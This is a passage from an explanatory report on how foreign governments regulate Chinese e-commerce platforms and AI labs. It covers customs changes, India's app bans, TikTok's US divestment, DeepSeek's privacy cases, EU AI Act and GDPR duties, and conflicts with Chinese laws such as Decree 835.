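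A few months before the AliExpress fine, Alibaba agreed to pay a larger sum, $600 million, to settle American allegations that it had sold and imported illegal drugs, regulated chemicals and pill-making equipment.

### The end of cheap parcels

For the shopping platforms, changes in customs rules may matter more than fines. Until 1 July 2026, goods worth less than €150 entered the EU free of customs duty, which suited companies that post single items from Chinese warehouses to European homes. The EU has replaced the exemption with a flat charge of €3 for each type of item in a parcel, so a shirt and a phone case sent together incur a charge of €6.

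EU governments said the exemption was unfair to European shops, which pay duty when they import in bulk, and that it encouraged sellers to understate the value of their goods. The charge applies to parcels from any country outside the EU, but it falls mostly on those from China, which sent about nine in ten of the EU's low-value parcels in 2024.

The United States ended its own duty exemption for parcels worth up to $800 in May 2025 for Chinese goods, and only in August for goods from other countries. According to The Next Web's *China is rewriting e-commerce law to tighten platform rules at home*, Chinese parcels then faced a 54% tariff or a flat $100 charge, and Temu reportedly lost more than half of its daily American users.

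France has gone further than the EU on clothing. In August 2026 it published penalties for "ultra-fast fashion" of €2 per pair of boxer shorts and €19.50 per jacket. Boursorama's *2 euros par caleçon et 19,50 euros par veste* (2026) describes the penalties as an offensive against companies like Shein and Temu.

These charges are not penalties for breaking the law. A platform can reduce them by importing in bulk to European warehouses or by selling fewer, longer-lasting clothes, but either change removes part of what kept its prices low.

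### India's bans

On 29 June 2020, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology blocked 59 Chinese apps, including TikTok, WeChat and Shein. Two weeks earlier, a clash on the Himalayan border had killed 20 Indian soldiers. The ministry used section 69A of the Information Technology Act, which lets the government block online content to protect India's sovereignty, defence or public order. The ministry said it had received complaints that apps were secretly sending users' data to servers abroad.

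By the end of November 2020 India had blocked 267 apps, including AliExpress, and it blocked more in 2022 and 2023. TikTok, which had around 200 million Indian users, said it followed Indian privacy law and had shared no data with the Chinese government. The Indian government sent the companies a long list of questions, found the answers unsatisfactory and made the first bans permanent in January 2021. In August 2025, when some Indians found they could open TikTok's website again, the Indian government said it had not lifted the block.

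Shein returned to India by handing control to a local company. Reliance Retail, part of India's largest private conglomerate, has run a Shein app there under licence since February 2025. The app sells clothes made in India and keeps customer data in the country.

### TikTok in the United States

In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which named ByteDance and TikTok and gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok. After that date, app stores and hosting companies that kept TikTok running would face penalties of up to $5,000 per user. TikTok had about 170 million American users, so the penalties could have reached $850 billion.

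The US government argued that Beijing could force ByteDance to hand over Americans' data or quietly change what they saw on TikTok. TikTok replied that the law violated free speech and that milder remedies existed. It had already spent heavily on "Project Texas", a scheme to keep American data on servers run by the software company Oracle, but officials did not trust it. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law on 17 January 2025 because of the risk to Americans' data.

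TikTok went offline in the United States for less than a day. President Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while his administration negotiated a sale, which closed on 22 January 2026. A new joint venture now runs the American app. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and the Emirati fund MGX each hold 15% of it. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just under the 20% at which the law counts a company as foreign-controlled. It also kept TikTok's American advertising and e-commerce businesses.

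The venture licenses ByteDance's recommendation algorithm and retrains it on American data. This appears to conflict with the law, which forbids a divested app from cooperating with its former owner on the algorithm. But the law lets the president decide whether a sale qualifies, and Trump decided this one did.

### Which cases could compliance have prevented?

Some of these measures penalized conduct, and the companies could have avoided them without changing owners. Temu could have tested its chargers, Shein could have advertised real discounts and asked users before placing cookies, and TikTok could have made children's accounts private from the start, as it later did. The plan's guidance could save companies money by helping them avoid such penalties.

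India's bans and the American TikTok law fail this test. Neither government accepted TikTok's assurances. The routes back into the two markets, Reliance's licence in India and the joint venture in the United States, both involved giving up control.

Some cases are only partly within a company's control. The European Commission is investigating whether Chinese subsidies have given Temu an unfair advantage. On 31 July 2026, it formally objected to Temu's conduct during an unannounced inspection in Ireland in December 2025, when Temu allegedly failed to meet "basic requests", according to MLex's *Temu faces EU objections over conduct during subsidy investigation* (2026). Sorainen (2026), a law firm, says these requests concerned Temu's EU management, IT systems and certain business records. Temu could have answered the requests differently, but it has less control over the Chinese state's industrial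 policy. It told Retail Insight Network that it had cooperated fully and had received no distorting subsidies.

Chinese platforms have also faced action abroad over sending user data to China. Iowa's attorney general sued Temu's companies in 2026, partly for allegedly doing this. Ireland fined TikTok €530 million over data transfers, and several governments have taken measures against DeepSeek. These actions reflect worries about what Chinese law allows the state to demand. Moving servers may help, but a Chinese parent company remains subject to Chinese law.

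### Discrimination and protectionism

Beijing and the companies often describe these measures as discrimination. In 2020 the Chinese embassy in New Delhi accused India of singling out Chinese apps on far-fetched grounds and abusing the national security exception in trade rules. China's foreign ministry compared the forced sale of TikTok to robbery. Sputnik's article presents Chinese platforms as the main target of European enforcement, and notes that AliExpress, Temu, Shein and TikTok are all on the EU's list of very large platforms.

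The charge is weakest for the DSA and privacy fines. The same EU list includes Amazon, Facebook and Booking.com, and the first company the European Commission fined under the DSA was Elon Musk's X, in December 2025. Chinese companies account for €750 million of the €870 million in the first three fines, but they are also far larger businesses than X, whose €120 million fine was probably a bigger share of its revenue. When the CNIL fined Shein €150 million over cookies, it also fined Google €325 million, France 24 (2025) reported.

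French policy on cheap fashion gives the companies a better argument. The Peninsula's *France hits Shein with 22mn euros in new fines over consumer violations* (2026) reports that trade minister Serge Papin responded to the June fines by accusing e-commerce platforms of "unfair competition". He may simply have meant that Shein gained by ignoring rules its rivals follow. The fashion penalties are harder to defend because the French Senate reworked the underlying bill in 2025 to hit Shein and Temu and largely spare European chains. Indonesia's communications minister was more explicit in 2024, when he said he would keep Temu out to protect small merchants.

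India's bans and the TikTok law discriminate by nationality on their face. Whether they are unjustified depends on how much weight one gives to a risk that neither government has publicly shown to have materialised. The American case is stronger because TikTok could argue its side before the appeals court in Washington and then the Supreme Court, and both accepted that there was a danger to data. India banned the apps during a border conflict and questioned the companies only afterwards. China is also poorly placed to object on principle, as it has blocked Facebook, YouTube and many other foreign services for well over a decade.

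In July 2026 China's market regulator and commerce ministry published draft changes to the E-Commerce Law that would provide for "countermeasures" to protect Chinese companies abroad. Comments on the draft closed on 4 August, less than three weeks before the action plan appeared with its promise of compliance guidance.

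## What must a Chinese AI lab do to comply with the law abroad?

A Chinese AI lab with users abroad must follow local privacy law when it handles their data. In the EU and South Korea, it must also follow new AI laws. The United States has no comparable federal statute, but it has barred its civilian agencies from using DeepSeek. A lab that publishes its model for others to run has fewer duties in the EU than one that runs the model for users on its own servers.

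DeepSeek is the best-documented case. Its chatbot topped app store charts around the world in January 2025, and by mid-February people in Italy and South Korea could no longer download it from the stores.

### DeepSeek in Italy, South Korea and Germany

On 28 January 2025 Italy's privacy regulator, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, why, on what legal basis, and whether it stored the data in China. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that EU law did not apply to it. The Garante (2025) called this answer "entirely unsatisfactory". On 30 January it ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data and opened an investigation.

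According to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*, the order lasts until DeepSeek has clarified and fixed every problem the regulator finds, and the company's lack of cooperation was one reason the regulator acted so fast. The decision, the Garante's *Provvedimento del 30 gennaio 2025* (2025), declares the processing unlawful and warns of criminal penalties and fines if DeepSeek ignores the order. The ban was still in force a year later, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (2026), a review of the company's regulatory cases. DeepSeek did cooperate with Italy's competition regulator. In January 2026, after the company made binding commitments, that regulator closed a case about whether the chatbot warned users clearly enough that its answers could be false.

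South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission (PIPC) made more progress with DeepSeek on privacy. The company admitted that it had not fully considered Korean law and suspended downloads on 15 February 2025 while it worked with the regulator, the Associated Press reported in *South Korea pauses downloads of DeepSeek's AI apps due to privacy concerns* (2025). Existing users could keep using the app.

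In April the PIPC reported that DeepSeek had sent Korean users' data to at least three companies in China and one in the United States without clear consent or any mention in its privacy policy, according to CADE's *Privacy violations*. One recipient, a ByteDance-linked cloud service called Volcano Engine, also received the prompts users typed into the chatbot. DeepSeek stopped sending it those prompts by 10 April. The PIPC had also complained that DeepSeek's users, unlike those of rival chatbots, could not opt out of having their prompts used for AI training. DeepSeek added an opt-out on 17 March, according to *DeepSeek ordered to revise personal data policies, delete mishandled user information*.

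The PIPC then recommended that DeepSeek delete the prompts it had sent to Volcano Engine, appoint a representative in South Korea and improve its security. According to Radio Free Asia's *China's DeepSeek transferred South Korean user info overseas* (2025), a recommendation counts as an official order if the company accepts it within ten days, and the company must report on its progress within 60 days. DeepSeek accepted some of the recommendations, published a privacy policy in Korean and reopened downloads on 28 April, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepSeek Resumes App Downloads in Korea After Two Months*. Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, lists the case as concluded on 27 November 2025.

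*DeepSeek One Year Later* attributes the difference between the two countries to the regulators' leverage, their means of holding the company accountable, and how much the company wanted each market. It leaves open whether DeepSeek was choosing which regulators to deal with or was too small to deal with them all at once. The Korean changes were not very difficult, though. A lab can write a privacy policy in the local language and add an opt-out before launch.

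On 6 May 2025, Berlin's data protection commissioner, Meike Kamp, asked DeepSeek to make its transfers of personal data to China lawful, stop them or withdraw its app from German stores. DeepSeek did none of these, according to the Berlin Data Protection Commissioner (2025), so on 27 June Kamp reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content.

Kamp used Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, which lets anyone report illegal content to the company hosting it. The company has to review the report but decides whether to remove anything. Cross-Border Data Forum's *From Transfers to Takedowns* objects that this makes app stores judge complicated privacy disputes, and that an app could end up illegal in one EU country and acceptable in another. That's a fair criticism, but a regulator has few better options against a company with no office or assets in the EU. It is unclear what Apple and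 Google decided.

### Bans on government use

A government does not need an AI law to decide what software its staff may install. Taiwan and Australia barred DeepSeek from government devices in early 2025, as did several American states, including Texas, New York and Virginia. The US Congress has barred DeepSeek's tools since about the same time, according to B.T.'s *USA giver egne myndigheder forbud mod brug af kinesisk AI* (2026). In its annual defence law of December 2025, Congress also required the Pentagon to remove DeepSeek's AI from military systems.

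The widest American ban came on 19 October 2026, when the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and any tools that other companies had built with them. The department has no authority over the military or the intelligence services (Hürriyet Daily News, *US bans use of China's DeepSeek by govt agencies*). One reason the department gave was the risk that sensitive data would reach China. *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (Woollacott, 2026) adds the risk of malware.

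Private companies and individuals can still use DeepSeek. *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that agencies may struggle to find every third-party tool that uses DeepSeek, since software companies do not always disclose which model their products use. The concern about data going to China is also weaker for some of these tools, because an American company that runs DeepSeek's published model on its own servers need not send prompts there. Only a concern about the model itself, such as the risk that it might write unsafe code, would justify removing such a tool.

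China's foreign and commerce ministries protested the next day. The commerce ministry called the ban discriminatory and promised "all necessary measures" if it caused substantive harm to China's interests, Zhang (2026) reported in *China vows to firmly protect firms' rights amid US DeepSeek ban*. As with the American TikTok law, better compliance would not remove the objection behind the ban.

### GDPR duties for a lab with no EU office

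DeepSeek's first answer to the Garante was wrong as a general statement of EU law. The GDPR applies to a company outside the EU if it offers goods or services to people in the EU or monitors their behaviour there. Regulators look for signs that a company wants European customers, such as a local language or prices in euros. A website that Europeans can open is not enough on its own. DeepSeek had no EU branch, but the law applied because its app was available in German and aimed at users in Germany, as The Decoder's *Deepseek faces possible removal from German app stores* explains.

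Once the GDPR applies, the lab needs a legal basis for each use of personal data. To answer a user's question, it can usually rely on its contract with that user. Training the next model on the same conversation is a different purpose, which requires either consent or a "legitimate interest". To rely on a legitimate interest, the lab must show that the interest is real, that it needs the data, and that users' rights do not outweigh the interest. Users can object to training on this basis. The same test applies to names and personal details in text the lab has collected from the web. The EU's privacy regulators accepted in December 2024 that a legitimate interest can justify AI training, but only after this kind of case-by-case assessment.

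The lab must also appoint, in writing, a representative whom users and regulators can contact, based in one of the EU countries where its users live. The exception for occasional, low-risk processing would not cover a popular chatbot. *DeepSeek One Year Later* describes this duty as an important enforcement lever, which makes sense because regulators have few other ways to reach the lab.

A company with an EU office that makes decisions about data deals mainly with the regulator in that country, as Shein does with Ireland for most GDPR matters. A lab without such an office, even if it has a representative, must answer to each national regulator separately, and in Germany to state regulators too. This is why the Italian and Berlin regulators could both act against DeepSeek. Opening an office may therefore simplify compliance for a lab with many European users.

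The lab must also explain its use of data in language users can understand, and give them copies of their data or delete it on request. It must keep the data secure and report a serious breach to the regulator within 72 hours. In January 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a DeepSeek database open to the internet, with more than a million log entries that included users' chats.

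GDPR fines can reach €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The rules could change, because a separate EU proposal to simplify data and privacy law was before the legislature in mid-2026, according to the law firm DLA Piper.

### The AI Act's duties for every general-purpose model

The EU AI Act sets separate duties for "general-purpose" models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into other companies' products. All the well-known Chinese language models fit this description. The duties fall on the provider, the company that develops the model and puts it on the EU market under its own name. They apply whether or not that company is in the EU, according to the law firm Steptoe.

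A provider has four basic duties:

- Write technical documentation on how it built and tested the model and what data it used. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises AI models, can ask for this. Companies that build the model into their products get a version too.
- Adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law. In particular, it must find and respect the "opt-outs" of publishers and artists who do not want their work used for training.
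- Publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.
- If it is based outside the EU, appoint an authorised representative there. This is a separate appointment from the GDPR one, although the same firm could do both jobs.

Taylor Wessing, a law firm, says the documentation must include details such as where the training data came from and how the lab selected it. The summary is much shorter but public. Slaughter and May says the lab must post it on its website and wherever else it distributes the model to the public, no later than the day the model reaches the EU market.

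Open-source models get a partial exemption, which could spare many Chinese labs some of this work. A provider can skip the technical documentation and the representative if the licence lets anyone use, change and share the model, and the provider publishes the weights and information about how the model works. It still needs the copyright policy, as CSIS's *DeepSeek* notes, and must still publish the summary. An open-weight model may not qualify if, for example, its licence bans certain commercial users.

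### Systemic risk

The exemption ends if the model poses "systemic risk". The law presumes this when a company has used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) to train it. A common rule of thumb estimates that number as six times the parameters the model uses for each word fragment, multiplied by the number of fragments it was trained on. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters at a time and trained on 14.8 trillion fragments:

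6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24

That is about a third of the threshold. The Act has no cut-off at 70 billion parameters, although some Chinese commentary puts the line there (张颖, 2026, *欧盟AI法案强制执行 中国大模型企业集体缺席透明度准则签署*). DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters in total, far more than that, but its training compute is well under the legal threshold. Chinese labs are known for efficient training, which here has a legal benefit as well as a financial one.

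The European Commission can classify a model below the compute threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds. These include the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data and the number of registered users, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. A company whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, but it can argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk.

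Providers of these models must test them, including with deliberate attacks, and assess and reduce the risks they find. The risks include cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Providers must also report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties are probably harder to meet for a lab that publishes its weights. A company that keeps its model on its own servers can watch for misuse and add safeguards later, but nobody can add them to copies others have already downloaded.

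### What the EU has postponed

In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through a law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, or Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Some headlines gave the impression that the EU had suspended the AI Act. It had postponed the rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that sort job applicants, but kept the duties for general-purpose models. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives most of the new dates, which fit into the existing timetable like this:

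| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for new general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Office can enforce those duties; chatbots must identify themselves as AI |
| 2 December 2026 | Machine-readable marks on AI content from systems launched before August 2026; bans on AI for sexual images of real people without consent and for child abuse material |
| 2 August 2027 | Duties for general-purpose models launched before August 2025 |
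| 2 December 2027 | Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products |

The December 2026 bans also cover a general chatbot or image generator if the company has not added reasonable safeguards and such images are therefore a foreseeable and repeatable result.

Since August the AI Office has been able to demand documents, test models, order changes and fine providers. It can also require a company to take a model off the market, as 高 (2026) explains in *欧盟AI监管进入"实质执法"阶段*. On 24 August the office sent formal requests for information to some providers. Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office now expects labs to have their documentation ready and a representative in place.

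More than 30 companies had to explain how they comply with copyright rules, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, did not name them but said they included developers that had not published the training-data form or had ignored informal questions. A company that fails to answer can receive a second request and then a fine.

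### Have Chinese labs signed up?

No well-known Chinese lab had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models by September 2026. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security. The code is voluntary. Signatories can use it to show that they comply with EU law, while other labs have to find another way to do so.

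Chinese labs have also not signed the EU's newer code on marking AI-generated content. About 190 organisations have, and 张颖 names the computer maker Lenovo as the only Chinese company identified among them.

Their record on training-data summaries is better and has improved quickly. On 7 August the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin could find a summary from only one Chinese provider, MiniMax (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). By December the lab's tracker, *GPAI Training Transparency*, also listed summaries from DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. The AI Office's August requests may have prompted some of these, but neither the office nor the companies have said who received the requests.

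The researchers grade each summary from A+ to F for transparency and for usefulness. DeepSeek-V4 got a D+ for both, near the bottom of the table. MiniMax's M3 and Tencent's Hy3 each got a C+ for transparency and a C for usefulness, slightly better than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which got a C+ and a D+. So poor summaries are a problem across the industry, and the best grades went mostly to small European projects. Alibaba and Moonshot do not appear in the tracker, even in its list of 46 models with missing summaries. That list is preliminary, so their absence proves little.

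### South Korea's AI Basic Act

South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026 and covers conduct abroad that affects Korean users or the Korean market. Companies must tell users in advance that a service uses generative AI, label its output, and make deepfakes clearly recognisable as such. Stricter duties apply to "high-impact" uses such as medicine, hiring and lending.

South Korea also requires developers of the largest models to assess and reduce risks and prepare for safety incidents. The threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's, so a model can count as a systemic risk in the EU without being subject to these South Korean rules.

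A foreign company must appoint a Korean representative if it has annual turnover of at least 1 trillion won (roughly $700 million), at least 10 billion won in AI service sales, or an average of a million Korean users a day. The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the government promised a grace period of at least a year before imposing any. Privacy law is still the bigger legal risk in South Korea. DeepSeek's two months without new Korean downloads in 2025 probably cost it more than the maximum fine.

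### One model, three routes into the EU

An imaginary lab in Hangzhou has no EU office and a worldwide turnover of €2 billion. In December 2026 it launches a new language model in the EU, trained with 5 × 10^24 operations, half the systemic-risk threshold. It offers the model as a chatbot app, through an API (which lets other companies' software use the model on the lab's servers) and as downloadable weights. A French software company wants to use the model to build a customer service chatbot.

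| Duty | Lab's own app | API | French company hosts the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright policy and training summary | Lab | Lab | Lab |
| Technical documentation and AI Act representative | Lab | Lab | Lab exempt if the release qualifies as open source |
| Telling users that they are talking to AI; marking its output | Lab | French company | French company |
| Main responsibility for users' data under the GDPR | Lab | French company | French company |
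| Data reaching China | Yes | Yes, if the servers are there | No, unless the French company sends it |

For the app, the lab does everything itself. It needs a legal basis for using the chats, two kinds of representative and a privacy policy in each language it targets. According to Orrick, the AI Office alone has supervised apps that run on their developer's own model since the July 2026 amendments. The lab would therefore not face a different AI regulator in each EU country, though it could still face different privacy regulators.

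With the API, the French company makes the product, so it must tell customers that they are talking to a machine. It also decides what their data is used for. The lab handles the data on the company's behalf, under a contract that limits what the lab may do. If the lab also trains future models on the customers' questions, it takes on full responsibility for that use and needs its own legal basis. The French company is still responsible for choosing a supplier that can protect the data, and it will want a good explanation before it sends customers' questions to China.

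When the French company downloads the weights and runs them in Lyon, the lab never sees a customer's question. Nearly all the duties towards users therefore fall on the French company, which also pays for the servers and security. It may accept this to save money. 张颖 cites an Estonian company, Floxy, whose costs fell by about 92% after it switched to DeepSeek-V3. But the French company cannot assume that the lab trained the model lawfully, because the EU's privacy regulators expect companies that deploy someone else's model to look into this.

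The lab still needs a copyright policy and public summary in all three cases. It is less certain here that the lab can skip the other requirements for the weights, because it also sells access to the same model. The exemption is meant for models that providers do not charge for, so a paid API gives the AI Office a reason to question whether it applies.

If the French company retrains the model for customer service, it usually remains a user of someone else's model. Under the European Commission's guidelines, it becomes the provider of a new model only if the retraining uses more than about a third of the compute used to train the original, and even then its duties cover only the changes. Some companies do more than this, such as Microsoft, which has published a training-data summary for MAI-DS-R1, its retrained version of DeepSeek's R1 model, according to the AI Accountability Lab.

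The lab could also try to keep its model out of the EU through the licence. Tencent did this with several of its Hunyuan models, whose licences excluded the EU, the United Kingdom and South Korea. If the French company ignored such a clause and built the model into a product for the EU, it would breach the licence, and the Commission would treat it as the model's provider. The company would then have to summarise training data it had never seen.

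The maximum AI Act fine for breaking the model rules is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, gives both figures. For the lab in Hangzhou the calculation is:

3% × €2 billion = €60 million

The percentage sets the limit for any company with a turnover above €500 million, since 3% of that is €15 million. A start-up with a turnover of €100 million could in theory be fined €15 million, or 15% of a year's revenue. Alibaba has annual revenue of about a trillion yuan, so its maximum fine would be around 30 billion yuan if the Commission counted the whole group. A serious GDPR breach in the app could add a fine of up to €80 million for the lab in the example.

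Collecting €60 million from a company with no office, staff or bank account in the EU would be difficult. The AI Office might do better to restrict the model. That would hurt the lab's app and API business, but it would not remove the copy already running in Lyon.

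## What happens when foreign law conflicts with Chinese law?

A Chinese company can break Chinese law by obeying a foreign order, most easily by giving a foreign authority data stored in China. Complying with Chinese law can also put it in breach of foreign law. EU privacy law, for example, restricts sending Europeans' data to China, partly because of what Chinese law lets the state demand from companies. A company can avoid many of these conflicts by keeping foreign users' data outside China and out of reach of its staff there. This does not help with sanctions, or when foreign investigators want records of the company's business in China.

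### Handing over data stored in China

Two Chinese laws from 2021 limit what data a company can give a foreign authority. Article 36 of the Data Security Law bars anyone in China from giving data stored in the country to a foreign court or law enforcement body without approval from the competent Chinese authorities. Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same rule to personal information.

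Both articles apply based on where the data is stored, regardless of the nationality of the people it describes. For example, they cover a French user's chats if the server is in Hangzhou. Even a reasonable foreign request can still need approval.

A company that breaches Article 36 risks a fine of up to 5 million yuan (about $700,000) and the loss of its business licence if the consequences are serious. The privacy law allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover for serious breaches.

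The EU has a similar rule. Under Article 48 of the GDPR, a foreign court's order for personal data can be recognized or enforced only if it is based on an international agreement, such as a legal assistance treaty. But the GDPR also gives companies other legal grounds for sending the data, while the Chinese rule always requires approval.

Foreign courts often don't accept such rules as an excuse. The US Supreme Court decided in 1987 that American judges can order a company to produce evidence even if another country's law forbids it. In 2019 a federal judge in Washington held three Chinese banks in contempt for withholding records about North Korean transactions and set fines of $50,000 a day. The banks had argued that US authorities should request the records from Beijing under the two countries' legal assistance treaty. The judge replied, in effect, that such requests had rarely produced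 results.

### Blocking rules and anti-sanctions law

China also has rules against obeying certain foreign laws, wherever the data is. The oldest of the main ones is the Ministry of Commerce's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (2021). These blocking rules are narrower than their title suggests, because Article 2 limits them to foreign measures that improperly stop Chinese companies from doing normal business with a third country.

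Secondary sanctions are the usual example of such a conflict. In April 2026 the US Treasury warned Chinese financial institutions that they could face sanctions for buying Iranian oil or holding Iranian money. Yuyuan Tantian, a commentary account linked to China's state broadcaster, cited that warning to explain why China needed stronger rules.

A Chinese company that meets such a restriction must report it to the ministry within 30 days. The ministry can then order companies not to comply, though a company may apply for an exemption. For years it issued no such order. CTILS's *China Upgrades Countermeasure Toolbox* presents the first order and the State Council's new regulations of 2026 as part of the same upgrade.

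The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, in force since June 2021, deals with foreign measures aimed at China itself. Articles 4 and 5 let the government put people and organisations on a "countermeasure list" if they help make or carry out "discriminatory restrictive measures" against Chinese citizens or companies. The government can also target the spouses of listed people and the senior managers of listed organisations. The law's implementing provisions specify which property officials can freeze, including bank deposits, shares and intellectual property. Article 12 of the law forbids anyone to carry out the foreign measures and lets injured Chinese companies sue.

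Most of the foreign laws that cause problems for Chinese platforms do not fit these two instruments. The GDPR, for example, does not bar Temu from trading with a third country such as Iran, and it applies to American and European companies too. India's app bans and the American TikTok law are much closer to "discriminatory restrictive measures". But when Apple and Google removed TikTok from their American app stores in January 2025, Beijing did not publicly punish either company under the Chinese law against such measures, although Apple in particular has a lot to lose in China.

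### How Decree 835 works

In April 2026 the State Council, China's cabinet, adopted broader rules against foreign extraterritorial jurisdiction, the application of a state's own law to conduct or companies outside its territory. Premier Li Qiang signed the rules as State Council Decree 835 on 7 April, and state media published them on 13 April. According to Morrison Foerster's *China Issues New Regulations Countering Foreign States’ Extraterritorial Restrictive Measures*, the decree was the first regulation at this level on the subject. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) identifies few new legal concepts in the decree and describes it as gathering and expanding tools that China had been building since 2020.

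The decree applies to "improper" (不当) jurisdiction, which translators also render as "unjustified" or "unlawful". Xinhua's *Regulations of the People's Republic of China on Countering Foreign Improper Extraterritorial* (2026) gives the test in Article 6. Officials have to consider:

- whether the foreign measure violates international law and the basic norms of international relations
- whether the conduct has an appropriate connection to the foreign country
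- whether the measure endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests, or harms the rights of Chinese citizens and organisations
- "other factors that should be considered"

The last item gives officials almost unlimited discretion. The European Chamber of Commerce in China criticised the decree's "broad scope, vague language and wide discretion" and said it went far beyond similar Western laws, according to the South China Morning Post's *How China reinforcing its legal shield against foreign pressure*.

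The Ministry of Justice leads the decision, together with other departments. A company can ask it to examine a foreign measure. If the ministry finds the measure improper, it may announce this publicly, after which nobody may carry it out or help to do so. A Chinese company with a special need to comply can apply to the ministry, stating its reasons and the scope of what it wants to do. CMS's *State Council Decree 835* notes that no public precedent shows when the ministry would agree.

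The ban also covers people and organisations outside China, according to the law firm Han Kun. The government can add foreign companies to a new "malicious entity list" if they promote or take part in an improper measure. It can then bar their staff from China, freeze their assets there, fine them or cut off their trade and data flows with Chinese partners.

The ministry can go further and issue a prohibition order to a particular company. A company that defies one risks fines, exclusion from government procurement, and limits on its foreign trade, data transfers and staff travel. According to CMS, Article 17 applies these penalties to breaches of a prohibition order or of China's countermeasures. A company that ignored only a general announcement might therefore escape them, but Chinese companies harmed as a result could still sue it for damages under Article 14. By August 2026, the ministry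 had not publicly issued any prohibition order, and the government had not publicly put anyone on the malicious entity list.

| Rule | What companies may not do | When it applies | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data Security Law, Article 36 | Give foreign authorities data stored in China | Always, unless China approves | Fine of up to 5m yuan, loss of licence |
| Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | The same, for personal information | Always, unless China approves | Fine of up to 50m yuan or 5% of turnover |
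| Blocking rules of 2021 | Obey certain foreign limits on trade with third countries | After an order from the Ministry of Commerce | Warning or fine |
| Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | Help carry out discriminatory measures against China | When a foreign measure is of this kind | Lawsuits; countermeasures |
| Decree 835 | Help carry out improper extraterritorial measures | In practice, after a Ministry of Justice announcement | Lawsuits; wider penalties for defying a prohibition order |

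### The ban on helping Brussels investigate JD.com

The ministry has used Decree 835 twice, both times against the EU's Foreign Subsidies Regulation. The first case, on 15 May 2026, concerned Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, and the second, on 19 August, concerned the shopping platform JD.com. The European Commission's investigation into Temu's alleged Chinese subsidies is based on the same regulation.

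Nuctech's dispute began in April 2024, when European Commission officials searched its offices in Warsaw and Rotterdam and demanded emails that it kept on servers in China. Nuctech argued that handing them over would break Chinese law. That August, the president of the EU's General Court refused to suspend the demand, partly because Nuctech had not proved that Chinese law prevented it from complying. The May announcement makes such proof easier for a company to produce.

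In the JD.com case, the Ministry of Justice objected to requests that Chinese organisations supply extensive information about their operations inside China, but according to CMS it did not dispute the EU's right to investigate. The ministry did not specify which requests went too far, so a bank in Shanghai that receives a question about a loan to JD.com has to guess whether answering would be illegal.

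If JD.com does not answer, the European Commission can decide the case on the facts it already has, which usually hurts the company. It can also fine a company up to 1% of its worldwide turnover for failing to supply information. JD.com's annual revenue is more than a trillion yuan, so its fine could exceed 10 billion yuan.

The JD.com announcement came two days before the action plan. The plan promises guidance, and companies will need it to explain what to do when Beijing forbids them to answer a foreign regulator.

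### Does Decree 835 put Chinese law above host-country law?

Some news outlets reported that Beijing requires Chinese companies abroad to put its laws above those of each host country. That is the headline of eju.tv's *Beijing exige a las empresas chinas en el extranjero* (2026), an article from the Argentine outlet Infobae, but the article's text says only that companies may face two incompatible legal duties.

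The decree contains no general rule against complying with foreign law. If a French regulator tells Shein to ask French visitors for consent before placing cookies, the conduct is clearly connected to France, and nothing in Article 6 suggests that Shein should refuse. Where China and another country both claim jurisdiction, Article 4 provides for treaties, diplomacy or talks between their authorities. CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026), a Chinese commentary, presents the decree as restrained. It also notes that the State Council has for the first time expressly affirmed China's own extraterritorial jurisdiction, so Beijing is claiming a power similar to the one it criticises.

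If the ministry has found a foreign measure improper, Chinese law forbids companies to comply with it, and the only lawful way around this is an exemption from the same ministry. The wording leaves it unclear whether the ban also covers measures the ministry has not assessed. The ministry "may" announce its findings, but the sentence that bans compliance does not mention an announcement. CMS reads the ban as following from an announcement, which is how the ministry has acted so far. A cautious company will still ask a Chinese lawyer before it answers a foreign request for records from China.

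### Two more drafts

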